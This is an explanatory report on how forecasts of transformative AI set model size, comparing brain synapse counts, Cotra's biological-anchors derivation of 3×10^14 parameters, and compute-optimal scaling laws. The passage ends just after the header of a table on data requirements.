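# Model size in forecasts of transformative AI: brain synapse counts and compute-optimal scaling

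## Why does a compute forecast need a model size?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several forecasts of when it will arrive rest on an estimate of training compute, the total arithmetic needed to train such a system. Current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers that training moves towards useful values. The more of these numbers a network has, the more arithmetic each training step takes. A forecaster who estimates training compute therefore usually also assumes a network size, sometimes without drawing attention to it.

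Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. An AI system could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists on some world-changing technology, or by doing, at roughly human cost, the jobs that employed most full-time workers in 2016. The definition does not consider consciousness or emotion. It is hard to use in a forecast because it concerns consequences, and nobody can calculate how much computation a consequence requires. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, therefore used a more concrete substitute. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Ajeya Cotra described it as the computation needed to train one model that would bring about the transition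 if people deployed many copies of it.

In a 2022 summary of Cotra's work, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave some reasons to base a forecast on computation rather than on ideas or data. Many of the algorithms behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power to run them. Computation is also easy to count, unlike algorithms. Epoch AI added that compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved only 44-fold since 2012. That comparison now looks weaker. The 44-fold figure comes from image classifiers, and Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, put algorithmic progress at about 200% a year, where Cotra had assumed about 30%. Alexander thinks this error is the main reason Cotra's forecast centred on the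 2050s, a date that no longer looks plausible.

The compute requirement and the date are separate estimates. Cotra first estimated how much computation a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, then how soon anyone could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips and better algorithms. Model size is an input to the first estimate, and a forecaster can get that estimate right but still get the date wrong.

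### Parameters, tokens and operations

A parameter is one learned number in a neural network, and N is the number of parameters in a model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token is about three quarters of an English word, although the ratio depends on the text and on the software that splits it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats, so training on the same text twice doubles D.

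A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP used in training. These totals are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^23. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of FLOP a chip or a brain performs each second.

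Forecasters also need a measure of how good a model is. They usually use loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Better predictions give a lower loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would reduce the loss to 0.69. No model reaches zero on ordinary text, because even an ideal reader cannot foresee every word.

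### What training costs

For a dense network, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six comes from counting the operations that one parameter takes part in as the network processes one token. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results, so each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass. The whole network therefore performs about 2N operations to make its prediction.

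Training also requires a backward pass through the network, which computes how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. Each layer receives an error signal from the layer above. It multiplies that signal by its inputs from the forward pass to get the correction for its own parameters, and by the parameters themselves to get the error signal for the layer below. Each of these two steps takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. The JAX tutorial *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the same count for whole matrices. The forward and backward passes together take 6N operations per token, or 6ND over D tokens.

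Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^9 × 2.02×10^10, or about 1.2×10^20 FLOP. A machine that sustained 10^15 operations per second would finish in about 34 hours. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the estimate is 3.15×10^23 FLOP, and the same machine would need about ten years.

The estimate leaves some things out. The lowest layer has no layer beneath it to pass an error signal to, so its backward pass takes only as much compute as its forward pass. Epoch AI's *Backward-forward FLOP ratio* also covers training in very small batches, where updating the parameters raises the ratio of backward to forward compute from the usual two to one towards three to one. The estimate also omits part of attention, the step in which a transformer (the design behind nearly all large language models) compares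 each token with the ones before it. This part uses no parameters, and the compute it needs grows with the length of the text in view. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it needs as much compute as the parameters do only when the text is twelve times as long, in tokens, as the network is wide. For a network 16,384 numbers wide, like DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, that is nearly 200,000 tokens.

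In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) checked 6ND against six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. They counted each model's operations one type at a time and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The formula fits Gopher less well. Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 5.0×10^23 FLOP, but Hoffmann and colleagues use 5.76×10^23 as its training compute and also mention a count of 6.3×10^23, made by a slightly different method. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14×10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, almost exactly the product above, but this is weak evidence that the formula is accurate, because the entries throughout that table follow 6ND so closely that most of them were probably calculated from it.

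An error of a quarter hardly matters in forecasts that differ by factors of thousands or millions, though it would matter to someone paying for the chips. The formula remains in general use. Epoch AI lists it among its methods for estimating the compute of existing models, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relies on it.

### Two numbers fix the third

Any two of N, D and C determine the third. A developer with a fixed number of chips and a deadline knows C in advance, so choosing N also sets the number of tokens, D, at C/(6N).

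DeepMind trained two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with roughly the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A model's capability therefore can't be predicted from C alone. A forecaster estimating how much computation transformative AI would need also has to make some assumption about how that computation is divided between parameters and data.

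The forecaster has less to work with than the developer, because C is the quantity being forecast. This leaves one equation with three unknowns, so the forecaster needs two more conditions to solve it.

One option is to choose N on independent grounds and then add a rule for how much data a model of that size needs. The choice of N then strongly affects the compute estimate, because larger models generally need more data as well as more computation per token. Hoffmann and colleagues project that going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters raises the appropriate amount of data from about 20 billion to 205 billion tokens, and the compute from 1.21×10^20 to 1.23×10^22 FLOP, roughly a hundredfold increase. Under such a rule, a forecaster who overstates N by two orders of magnitude overstates C by four.

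A forecaster can instead choose a level of performance, expressed as a loss, and work backwards to N and D. Many combinations of N and D reach the same loss because, within limits, a smaller network can make up for its size with more data. These combinations require different amounts of compute, and only one minimizes 6ND. Solving for that combination gives both N and D, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a model size. The resulting N can still be wrong, but only if the performance target or the formula that links loss to N and D is wrong.

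A forecast can do without a model size by estimating total compute directly. Cotra did this in two of the report's six estimates. One counts the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons evolved, and comes to about 10^41 FLOP. The other starts from the computation a single human brain performs between birth and age 32, and comes to about 10^28 FLOP after adjustments. The two estimates are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, so they do little to narrow the range, and Cotra gave them a combined weight of only 15%.

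### A size from the brain or a size from a loss

Cotra's report gives 65% of its weight to three estimates called the neural network anchors. In these, Cotra assumes that a transformative model would run on about as much computation as a human brain, and would have as many parameters as a network of 2020 design normally has at that level of computation. The resulting model size centres on 3×10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 and slightly below the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in the brain. The amount of data depends on that size and on an assumption about how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Cotra was very unsure of this assumption, which can move the median estimate from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP for the same model size.

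Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, start from performance instead of the brain, in what Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. Their target is a model whose writing an expert could not reliably tell from a human's over a long text, such as a scientific paper. They translate that target into a loss, then use a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from N and D, to find the model that would reach it with the least compute. They criticise Cotra's method for having so many free variables that its answers spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude, and for being hard to test before human-level AI exists. Their own result also spans a very wide range. It depends on how long the indistinguishable text must be and how much slower a human judge is than an ideal one, and they used estimates from Epoch staff for both. They present the result as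 an upper bound because a model might do human work well without imitating humans so closely.

The two methods differ in more than model size, so comparing their results does not isolate its effect. Cotra's estimates are for 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI's requirement is for 2023 algorithms. Cotra's medians are central estimates, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu give an upper bound. The two methods also derive their data requirements differently.

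Because C is a product, we can separate the contributions of model size and data by counting orders of magnitude. If one estimate's N is a hundred times larger than another's and its D is a thousand times larger, its C is five orders of magnitude larger, and two of those five come from model size. Cotra's formula uses different units but has the same form, with compute per unit of data multiplied by the amount of data. How much of the difference between the two methods' compute estimates comes from model size, which one method takes from the brain and the other derives from a target loss?

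## How many synapses does a human brain have, and is a synapse like a parameter?

To set a model's size by analogy with the brain, a forecaster needs an estimate of how many synapses (connections between neurons) the brain has and a reason to treat each one as worth about one parameter. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report that Cotra drew on, gives the usual estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and cites a neuroscience textbook for it. The textbook's range comes from multiplying about 10^11 neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Its tenfold width therefore comes entirely from the number of synapses per neuron, and the range isn't based on a count of synapses across a whole brain.

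Multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron may count each synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product because every synapse belongs to two neurons. That is correct if the per-neuron number includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but wrong if it includes only incoming ones. The textbook's wording, that a neuron "forms and receives" this many, could mean either.

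### Neurons

The number of neurons in a human brain is more certain than the number of synapses per neuron. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) broke brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, counted them in small samples and scaled up. Their average was 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that this average comes from only four men's brains, with between 79 and 95 billion neurons each, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Goriely found no convincing explanation for the gap, but it hardly matters for forecasting because it is small compared with the tenfold uncertainty in synapses per neuron.

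The location of the neurons matters much more. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Nearly all the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and most of those are tiny cells with only a handful of incoming synapses. A synapses-per-neuron figure that is right for the cortex is therefore far too high for the whole brain.

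### Synapses in the cortex

The main measurement of human synapses comes from Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003), in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*. Stereology estimates three-dimensional quantities from thin slices. The team studied the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, in five men who had died at an average age of about 22. They sliced one hemisphere of each brain and laid a grid of points over the slices to estimate the volume of the neocortex. Then they took two small blocks at random from each of four regions and photographed pairs of neighbouring ultrathin sections under an electron microscope.

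Tang and colleagues counted the synapses that appeared in one tissue section of a pair but not in its neighbour. Each synapse has only one edge in a given direction, so large and small synapses were equally likely to be counted. Counting every synapse in a single section would have overcounted large ones, which are more likely to cross it. After correcting for 22% tissue shrinkage during preparation, they found a density of about 280 million synapses per cubic millimetre. The neocortex averaged 590 cubic centimetres, which gives 165 trillion synapses, or 1.65×10^14. The five brains ranged from 130 to 193 trillion.

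The team counted 1,440 synapses, an average of 288 per brain, so each one stands for more than 500 billion others. They estimated the resulting sampling error at about 14% for a single brain. Estimates for individual regions were much less certain. For the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, the estimates were between 11 and 15 trillion synapses in four of the men and 55 trillion in the fifth.

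Two other papers give similar totals, but they are not independent confirmation. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), an earlier paper by largely the same team, gives a total of 164 trillion, also from the brains of five young men. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), by Pakkenberg and colleagues, gives a rounded 150 trillion, and Pakkenberg was also one of Tang's co-authors. The 2001 paper does address the worry that synapses decay after death. The researchers kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs in mortuary-like conditions for two days, and synapse density fell by a statistically insignificant 3.9%.

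The number of synapses also varies with age. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* reports that density in this region peaks between the ages of one and two at about 50% above the adult average, then declines until about age 16. A count made in adults therefore understates the number of connections a young child has for learning.

### Reconstructions of whole blocks of tissue

Newer work tries to find every synapse in a small block of tissue instead of sampling. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) used tissue that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman's temporal lobe to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut it into about 5,000 sections, imaged each one and trained a classifier to mark the synapses. The classifier marked 149.9 million in 1.05 cubic millimetres, and the team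 estimated 152.8 million after correcting for its measured errors.

This works out at about 146 million per cubic millimetre, roughly half the density that Tang and colleagues found. The choice of tissue may explain part of the gap. The block extends into the white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance fibres and has few synapses, so its average density is lower. It also comes from one spot in one patient, and the team could not rule out subtle effects of epilepsy or its treatment.

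The number of synapses per neuron differs in the opposite direction. The block contained 16,087 neurons, with about 9,500 synapses each, compared with 6,940 in Tang's study. Tang's figure depends on the neuron count used. Tang and colleagues took theirs from an earlier stereological study, and their figures imply it was about 24 billion. Dividing the same 165 trillion synapses by the 16 billion neurons from the nuclei method gives about 10,300 per neuron. Multiplying synapse density by volume avoids this problem because it doesn't require a neuron count.

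Synapses are denser in mouse tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the MICrONS project's reconstruction of a block measuring 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, which contained about half a billion synapses, or some 540 million per cubic millimetre. Computer models of the human cortex sometimes use even higher densities. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, for example, uses 660 million per cubic millimetre.

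Multiplying each density by the same volume of neocortex, 590 cubic centimetres, shows how much the choice matters.

| Source of the density | Tissue | Synapses per mm³ | Total for a human neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | One site in one woman, including some white matter | 146 million | 0.9×10^14 |
| Tang and colleagues | Neocortex of five young men | 280 million | 1.7×10^14 |
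| Bae and colleagues | Visual cortex of one mouse | 540 million | 3.2×10^14 |
| *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* | Density chosen for a simulation | 660 million | 3.9×10^14 |

The table includes the mouse row as a warning against applying mouse densities to a human brain. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that neurons in their human sample were nearly ten times sparser than in comparable mouse cortex. Of the four totals, Tang's deserves the most weight because it is the only one based on random sampling across the whole human neocortex.

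### From the cortex to the whole brain

Some of the larger published totals seem to apply the cortex's synapses per neuron to the whole brain. AI Impacts, a project that researches AI forecasting questions, traced one figure of 7×10^14 to multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each, and suspected a mistake. The 7,000 is close to Tang's number for the neocortex, but most of the 100 billion neurons are outside it. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists 3.6×10^14 for the cortex alone, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, with a warning that this number does not appear in the cited source.

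By a rough estimate, the rest of the brain adds less than a tenth as many synapses as Tang's 165 trillion. The cerebellum's 69 billion or so neurons are mostly granule cells, which receive about five synapses each, or about 0.35 trillion in total. Its roughly 15 million Purkinje cells receive far more, but even at 100,000 each they add only 1.5 trillion. By Azevedo's count, fewer than a billion neurons lie outside the cortex and cerebellum, and at 10,000 synapses each they would add at most 10 trillion.

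The whole-brain total then comes to about 1.8×10^14. According to Carlsmith, AI Impacts has suggested a range of 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14. The 3×10^14 parameters in Cotra's report are within a factor of two of the best-supported count, but no direct measurement supports 10^15.

### What a synapse does that a parameter doesn't

In a simple picture of how neurons work, a neuron that fires sends a brief electrical spike to its synapses, and each synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. Neuroscientists summarise the size of this effect as a synaptic weight, which changes with experience. A parameter has the same role in an artificial network, where it sets how strongly one unit affects another.

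Many synapses are unreliable, and at some release sites a spike has less than a one in ten chance of releasing any neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across. Synapses also change in strength over several timescales, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Carlsmith thought that imitating the randomness in release would probably take little compute, but Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he consulted, considered it an open question whether the brain uses that randomness in more complicated ways.

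Some synapses are also partly redundant. If one neuron makes five synapses on another, a simple artificial network could represent them all with one parameter. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that 96.5% of connections in their automated reconstruction had only one synapse, though they warn that broken axons in the reconstruction hide some connections with several. When they corrected one neuron's axon by hand, 72% of its 397 partners received one synapse, and one partner received 53. By those figures, that neuron has at least a quarter fewer connections than synapses, but the team chose it because it had an unusually strong connection.

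Artificial networks can also reuse parameters in ways that brains can't. An image-recognition network often applies the same small set of parameters at every position in a picture, so it only has to learn how to detect edges once. The visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Synapse counts therefore tend to overstate how many parameters such a task needs.

Unlike a parameter in a dense network, a synapse can store information in which neurons it connects, as well as in its strength. The designer of a dense network decides which units connect, and training changes only the strengths, whereas synapses in a brain grow and disappear throughout life. Specifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, far more than anyone attributes to a synapse's strength. However, any given neuron can't physically reach most of the others, and nobody knows how much of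 the wiring depends on learning.

### Storage per synapse and per parameter

We can compare a synapse with a parameter by how much information each can hold, measured in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and something with 16 equally likely, distinguishable states holds four bits.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of synapses that the same axon had made on the same branch of a receiving neuron in a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Both synapses in such a pair have had nearly the same history of signals, so they should be almost equally large if the brain sets synapse size precisely, and they were. The researchers used the remaining differences to estimate the noise, and from that they estimated that the observed range contained about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed such measurements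 with a different statistical method and got 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

Carlsmith lists much lower estimates of 0.25 bits, about one bit, and three to five bits, and cites work suggesting that some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths. The size measurements are also indirect, because they show that the brain can set synapses to many different sizes but not whether it can later read out all the information those sizes could hold.

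Researchers can test storage in language models more directly. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, so they knew how much information the text contained, and then checked how much of it the models could reproduce. The models held about two bits per parameter after about a thousand exposures to each fact, and about one bit after a hundred. For *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised this only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so the models do not use most of a parameter's precision for memorisation.

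| What 3×10^14 units would store | Bits per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses, lowest estimate | 0.25 | 9 terabytes |
| Synapses with two strengths | 1 | 38 terabytes |
| Synapses, from size measurements | 4.7 | 176 terabytes |
| Parameters, facts recalled | 2 | 75 terabytes |
| Parameters, random data memorised | 3.6 | 135 terabytes |

If only storage mattered, 3×10^14 synapses would be equivalent to between 2×10^13 parameters (at 0.25 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter) and 7×10^14 (at 4.7 bits per synapse and 2 bits per parameter). An estimate of one parameter per synapse could therefore be more than ten times too high, but is unlikely to be much more than twice too low. The upper figure also overstates the synapse's relative capacity, because it compares what a synapse could hold in principle with what a model has been shown to recall.

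Synapses and parameters do more than store information, though. A parameter also takes part in computation, and two networks with equal memory can differ greatly in what they can do with it.

### Imitating one neuron

A well-known experiment seems to show that the brain is far more powerful than its synapse count suggests. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) used a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal neuron, a large and common type of cell in the cortex. They fed it many patterns of incoming spikes, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict the firing to the nearest millisecond. A network needed five to eight layers and about a thousand artificial units in total to predict the firing well.

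The difficulty came mostly from NMDA receptors, which are channels at the synapse. Their effect depends on the voltage around them, so neighbouring inputs on the same branch can reinforce one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to reproduce the cell's behaviour.

The forecasts concern a model that matches what a brain can do. Such a model need not reproduce how each neuron behaves, so forecasters need not multiply the brain's size by a thousand. Engineers need equations with some twenty parameters to describe a transistor accurately, yet a digital chip uses it as a switch. A neuron's exact firing times may likewise contain a good deal of detail that doesn't contribute to thought. Carlsmith points out more generally that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

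The experiment also didn't test how efficiently simulated biological neurons can imitate an artificial network. They might be just as inefficient, in which case the factor of a thousand would partly reflect the difficulty of making one kind of system imitate another. The experiment didn't test whether the factor holds for groups of neurons either. A network that imitated a whole circuit might need far fewer than a thousand units per cell, because it would only have to reproduce the circuit's output.

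Even if every detail of the neuron mattered, the number of learned parameters might not rise in proportion to that detail. Much of a neuron's response comes from its shape and ion channels, which cells of the same type largely share. A model could store one description of that response and reuse it for millions of neurons, keeping separate values only for their synapse strengths. The model would need more computation per parameter, which affects the conversion from synapses to FLOP more than it affects N.

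The result is some evidence that a synapse does more than a parameter. If one artificial unit had been enough to imitate this cell, that would have been strong evidence that a synapse does no more than a parameter, but the experiment showed that one was not enough. The result might understate the complexity of real neurons, since the networks were imitating a simulation. But most people who knew some biology would have expected a living cell to be hard to imitate, so the finding should shift a forecast only slightly.

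### Animals and brain regions

Another approach is to compare existing models with brains of a similar size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about as many as there are synapses in 0.6 cubic centimetres of human neocortex, or roughly a thousandth of the whole. At the density that Bae and colleagues found, a mouse's entire neocortex has fewer than 175 billion synapses. But mice and language models have almost no tasks in common. GPT-3 can write a passable essay, and a mouse can find food in a cluttered field while avoiding owls, so there is no shared test of whether equal numbers of parameters and synapses give equal ability.

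The smallest nervous systems give more reason for caution about equating a synapse with a parameter. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. A network with 7,000 parameters is tiny by current standards, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. It may take many parameters to model each connection in such a small animal. The obstacle may also just be missing data, since a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong the connections are.

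Brain regions are a better match, because some of them specialise in tasks that models also perform. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are important for language, take up roughly 6% of the cortex. If the whole cortex has 16 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, these two areas have about a trillion synapses. Google's 2022 language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, so by this estimate language models were already within a factor of two of the size of the brain's language areas.

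The match depends on assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron, which is the bottom of the textbook range and about a seventh of what Tang and colleagues measured. By their total, 6% of the neocortex has about 10 trillion synapses, 18 times PaLM's parameter count. The choice of brain areas is imprecise too, because those areas also help control speech, and writing a sensible paragraph draws on knowledge and reasoning from elsewhere in the brain.

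The ratio is very different for hearing. The auditory cortex is about 7% of the cortex, or about 12 trillion synapses by Tang's count. OpenAI's Whisper, also from 2022, approached human accuracy at transcribing English speech with about 1.5 billion parameters, nearly 8,000 times fewer. The auditory cortex also locates sounds and follows music, among other things, so this comparison overstates how many synapses the brain uses for transcription. Still, one synapse cannot be worth a fixed number of parameters if the ratio is 18 for language and 8,000 for speech recognition. Measured synapse densities differ by a factor of less than five, so for a forecaster who sets N from the brain, the conversion from synapses to parameters is a much larger potential source of error than the synapse count.

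## How does the biological anchors report reach 3×10^14 parameters, and what training does that imply?

In the biological anchors report, Cotra derived the model's parameter count from the number of operations a brain performs each second, and compared the result with the brain's synapse count only at the end. People often summarise the report, inaccurately, as giving its model one parameter for every synapse.

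She began with computation because it is easier to compare across different kinds of program. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mostly on handwritten rules. It had some learned parameters, but their number is a poor guide to how much computation it did.

### From synapses to operations

One method in Carlsmith's report is to multiply the number of signals that pass through synapses each second by the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one signal. The usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average, gives 10^13 to 2×10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, a brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 is in the middle of that range on a log scale.

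Most of the uncertainty in the compute estimate comes from the firing rate and the FLOP per signal. With the middle values for both, the better-supported count of 1.8×10^14 synapses gives 8×10^14 FLOP per second, close to 10^15. One FLOP per signal is enough to add a fixed weight to the receiving neuron's total, while 100 allows for more complicated behaviour at the synapse. If neurons are more complicated than that, the compute estimate would have to rise, and so would the parameter count in Cotra's method.

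A computer can run a model faster or slower than a brain works, so Cotra measured the computation needed to run a model in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, which is three or four words for ordinary reading. A model that uses a thousand times as many FLOP per second as a brain, but also reads a thousand times as fast as a person, matches the brain on this measure.

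Cotra then multiplied the brain's 10^15 by ten. Some adjustment is necessary because the brain's figure stays the same as algorithms improve. Using it unchanged would imply that a network designed in 1980 could match a brain with as little computation as one designed in 2020.

Cotra chose the size of the adjustment by judgement. She cited a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which human technologies used ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts. On the other hand, a transformative model can do without many abilities that brains evolved for survival. She also compared existing models with animals. Her framework implied that the best models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing obviously inconsistent with that. These comparisons are too loose to distinguish a factor of ten from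 three or thirty, so she widened her uncertainty at this step. Her resulting distribution was centred on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

### From operations to parameters

In most kinds of neural network, the computation in one forward pass rises in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra put the ratio at 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass for typical designs. A simple dense network uses about 2. Networks that reuse their parameters at many positions in an image use many more, and a few pure image-processing models exceed 100, but she considered those image-processing models less relevant to transformative AI than language models or game-playing agents.

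The calculation also requires the number of passes the model makes per subjective second, which Cotra estimated at 0.1 to 10 on several grounds. If parameters are like synapses, the model should use each one about as often as a synapse receives a signal, or 0.1 to 2 times a second. A model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up with people, who speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4. If each pass instead produces one action, matching human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds takes 4 to 10 passes a second.

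Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. A model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.

The middle of that range is 10^15, but Cotra expected researchers to favour designs that do more computation per parameter, because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. She therefore divided 10^16 by about 30 instead of 10, which gives 3×10^14. She described the choice as a simplification, and it doesn't fit a dense language model especially well. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token and about five tokens a second, such a model performs 10 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, so one that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have 10^15 parameters.

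*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), which relies heavily on Cotra's work, gets a similar answer from different choices. It makes no allowance for inferior designs and assumes that one forward pass does one second of brain computation, at 10 FLOP per parameter. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP then corresponds to 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. It roughly doubles both ends of this range because, to reach the same loss, a model trained with an efficient balance of size and data has to be 2 to 2.25 times as large as one trained until it stops improving. The middle of the final range is 2×10^14 parameters. This is meant as an upper bound on the size needed for any task a brain can do in a second, and many such tasks should take far smaller models.

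### Why the result is close to the synapse count

It would be easy to take the match between 3×10^14 parameters and the number of synapses as confirmation that a synapse is worth about one parameter. But the synapse count is one of the inputs. Writing S for the number of synapses, the steps above amount to:

P = S × (signals per second) × (FLOP per signal) × 10 ÷ 30

P is the number of parameters, which this report writes as N elsewhere. At the middle values of the two ranges, 0.45 signals per second and 10 FLOP per signal, the formula gives about 1.5 parameters per synapse. If the brain had ten times as many synapses, the formula would give ten times as many parameters, so the parameter and synapse counts would match just as well.

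The match therefore shows only that the other factors happen to multiply to about one. None of them is known to within a factor of three, and one of Cotra's grounds for the pass rate already treats parameters as analogous to synapses. The calculation still improves on a plain synapse count because it can account for differences in how much computation a synapse and a parameter do. A forecaster who learns that each signal is worth 100 FLOP rather than 10 can work out how the model size should change.

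### How much data a model of that size needs

Cotra's formula for training compute is:

C = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's computation in FLOP per subjective second, 10^16 in the central case. K × P^α is the number of data points needed in training, where K is a constant and α determines how quickly that number grows with the parameter count P. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds per data point. For a model that learns to predict the next token, a data point is roughly a token.

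F is about 30 FLOP per parameter, so a data point lasting one subjective second takes about 30P FLOP, compared with 6N FLOP for a token in C ≈ 6ND. Cotra's formula has no separate factor for the backward pass. Adding one would triple the total, but that is small compared with the uncertainty in the other terms.

If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much data. If α is 0.8, it needs 6.3 times as much. Cotra used 0.8 as the median, as a compromise between several lines of evidence. Many theoretical results imply an α of 1, meaning that the data needed to reach a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of parameters. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues on language models supported either 0.37 or 0.74. The lower exponent describes how a developer with a growing compute budget should increase the data as the model grows. The higher one describes how much more data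 a larger model needs to avoid overfitting, which is learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

The derivation in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* shows where such an exponent can come from. The loss formula of Kaplan and colleagues adds a term that shrinks as the model grows to a term that shrinks as the data grows:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

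N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D describe how quickly loss falls with more parameters and more data. For a fixed amount of compute, and so a fixed product of N and D, the loss is lowest when the two terms stay in a constant ratio. D must then grow in proportion to N^(α_N/α_D), which is about N^0.74 with the fitted values. The same experiments therefore gave two quite different exponents for efficient training, depending on which fitted law a forecaster started from.

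Experiments in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness and colleagues (2017), implied an exponent of 1.39 across several kinds of task. Cotra gave this result less weight because Hestness and colleagues had looked for the amount of data at which a model can no longer overfit, without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. A forecaster wants to know how much data a well-trained model needs to reach a given level of performance, which the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues came closer to measuring.

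The choice of α matters more the further a forecaster extrapolates. The table below assumes that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were the right amount of data for its 175 billion parameters, then uses each value of α to extrapolate the data requirement to 3×10^14 parameters. The last column uses an effective horizon of 32 subjective seconds.

| Exponent α | Basis | Data points at 3×10^14 parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
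|---|---|---|---|
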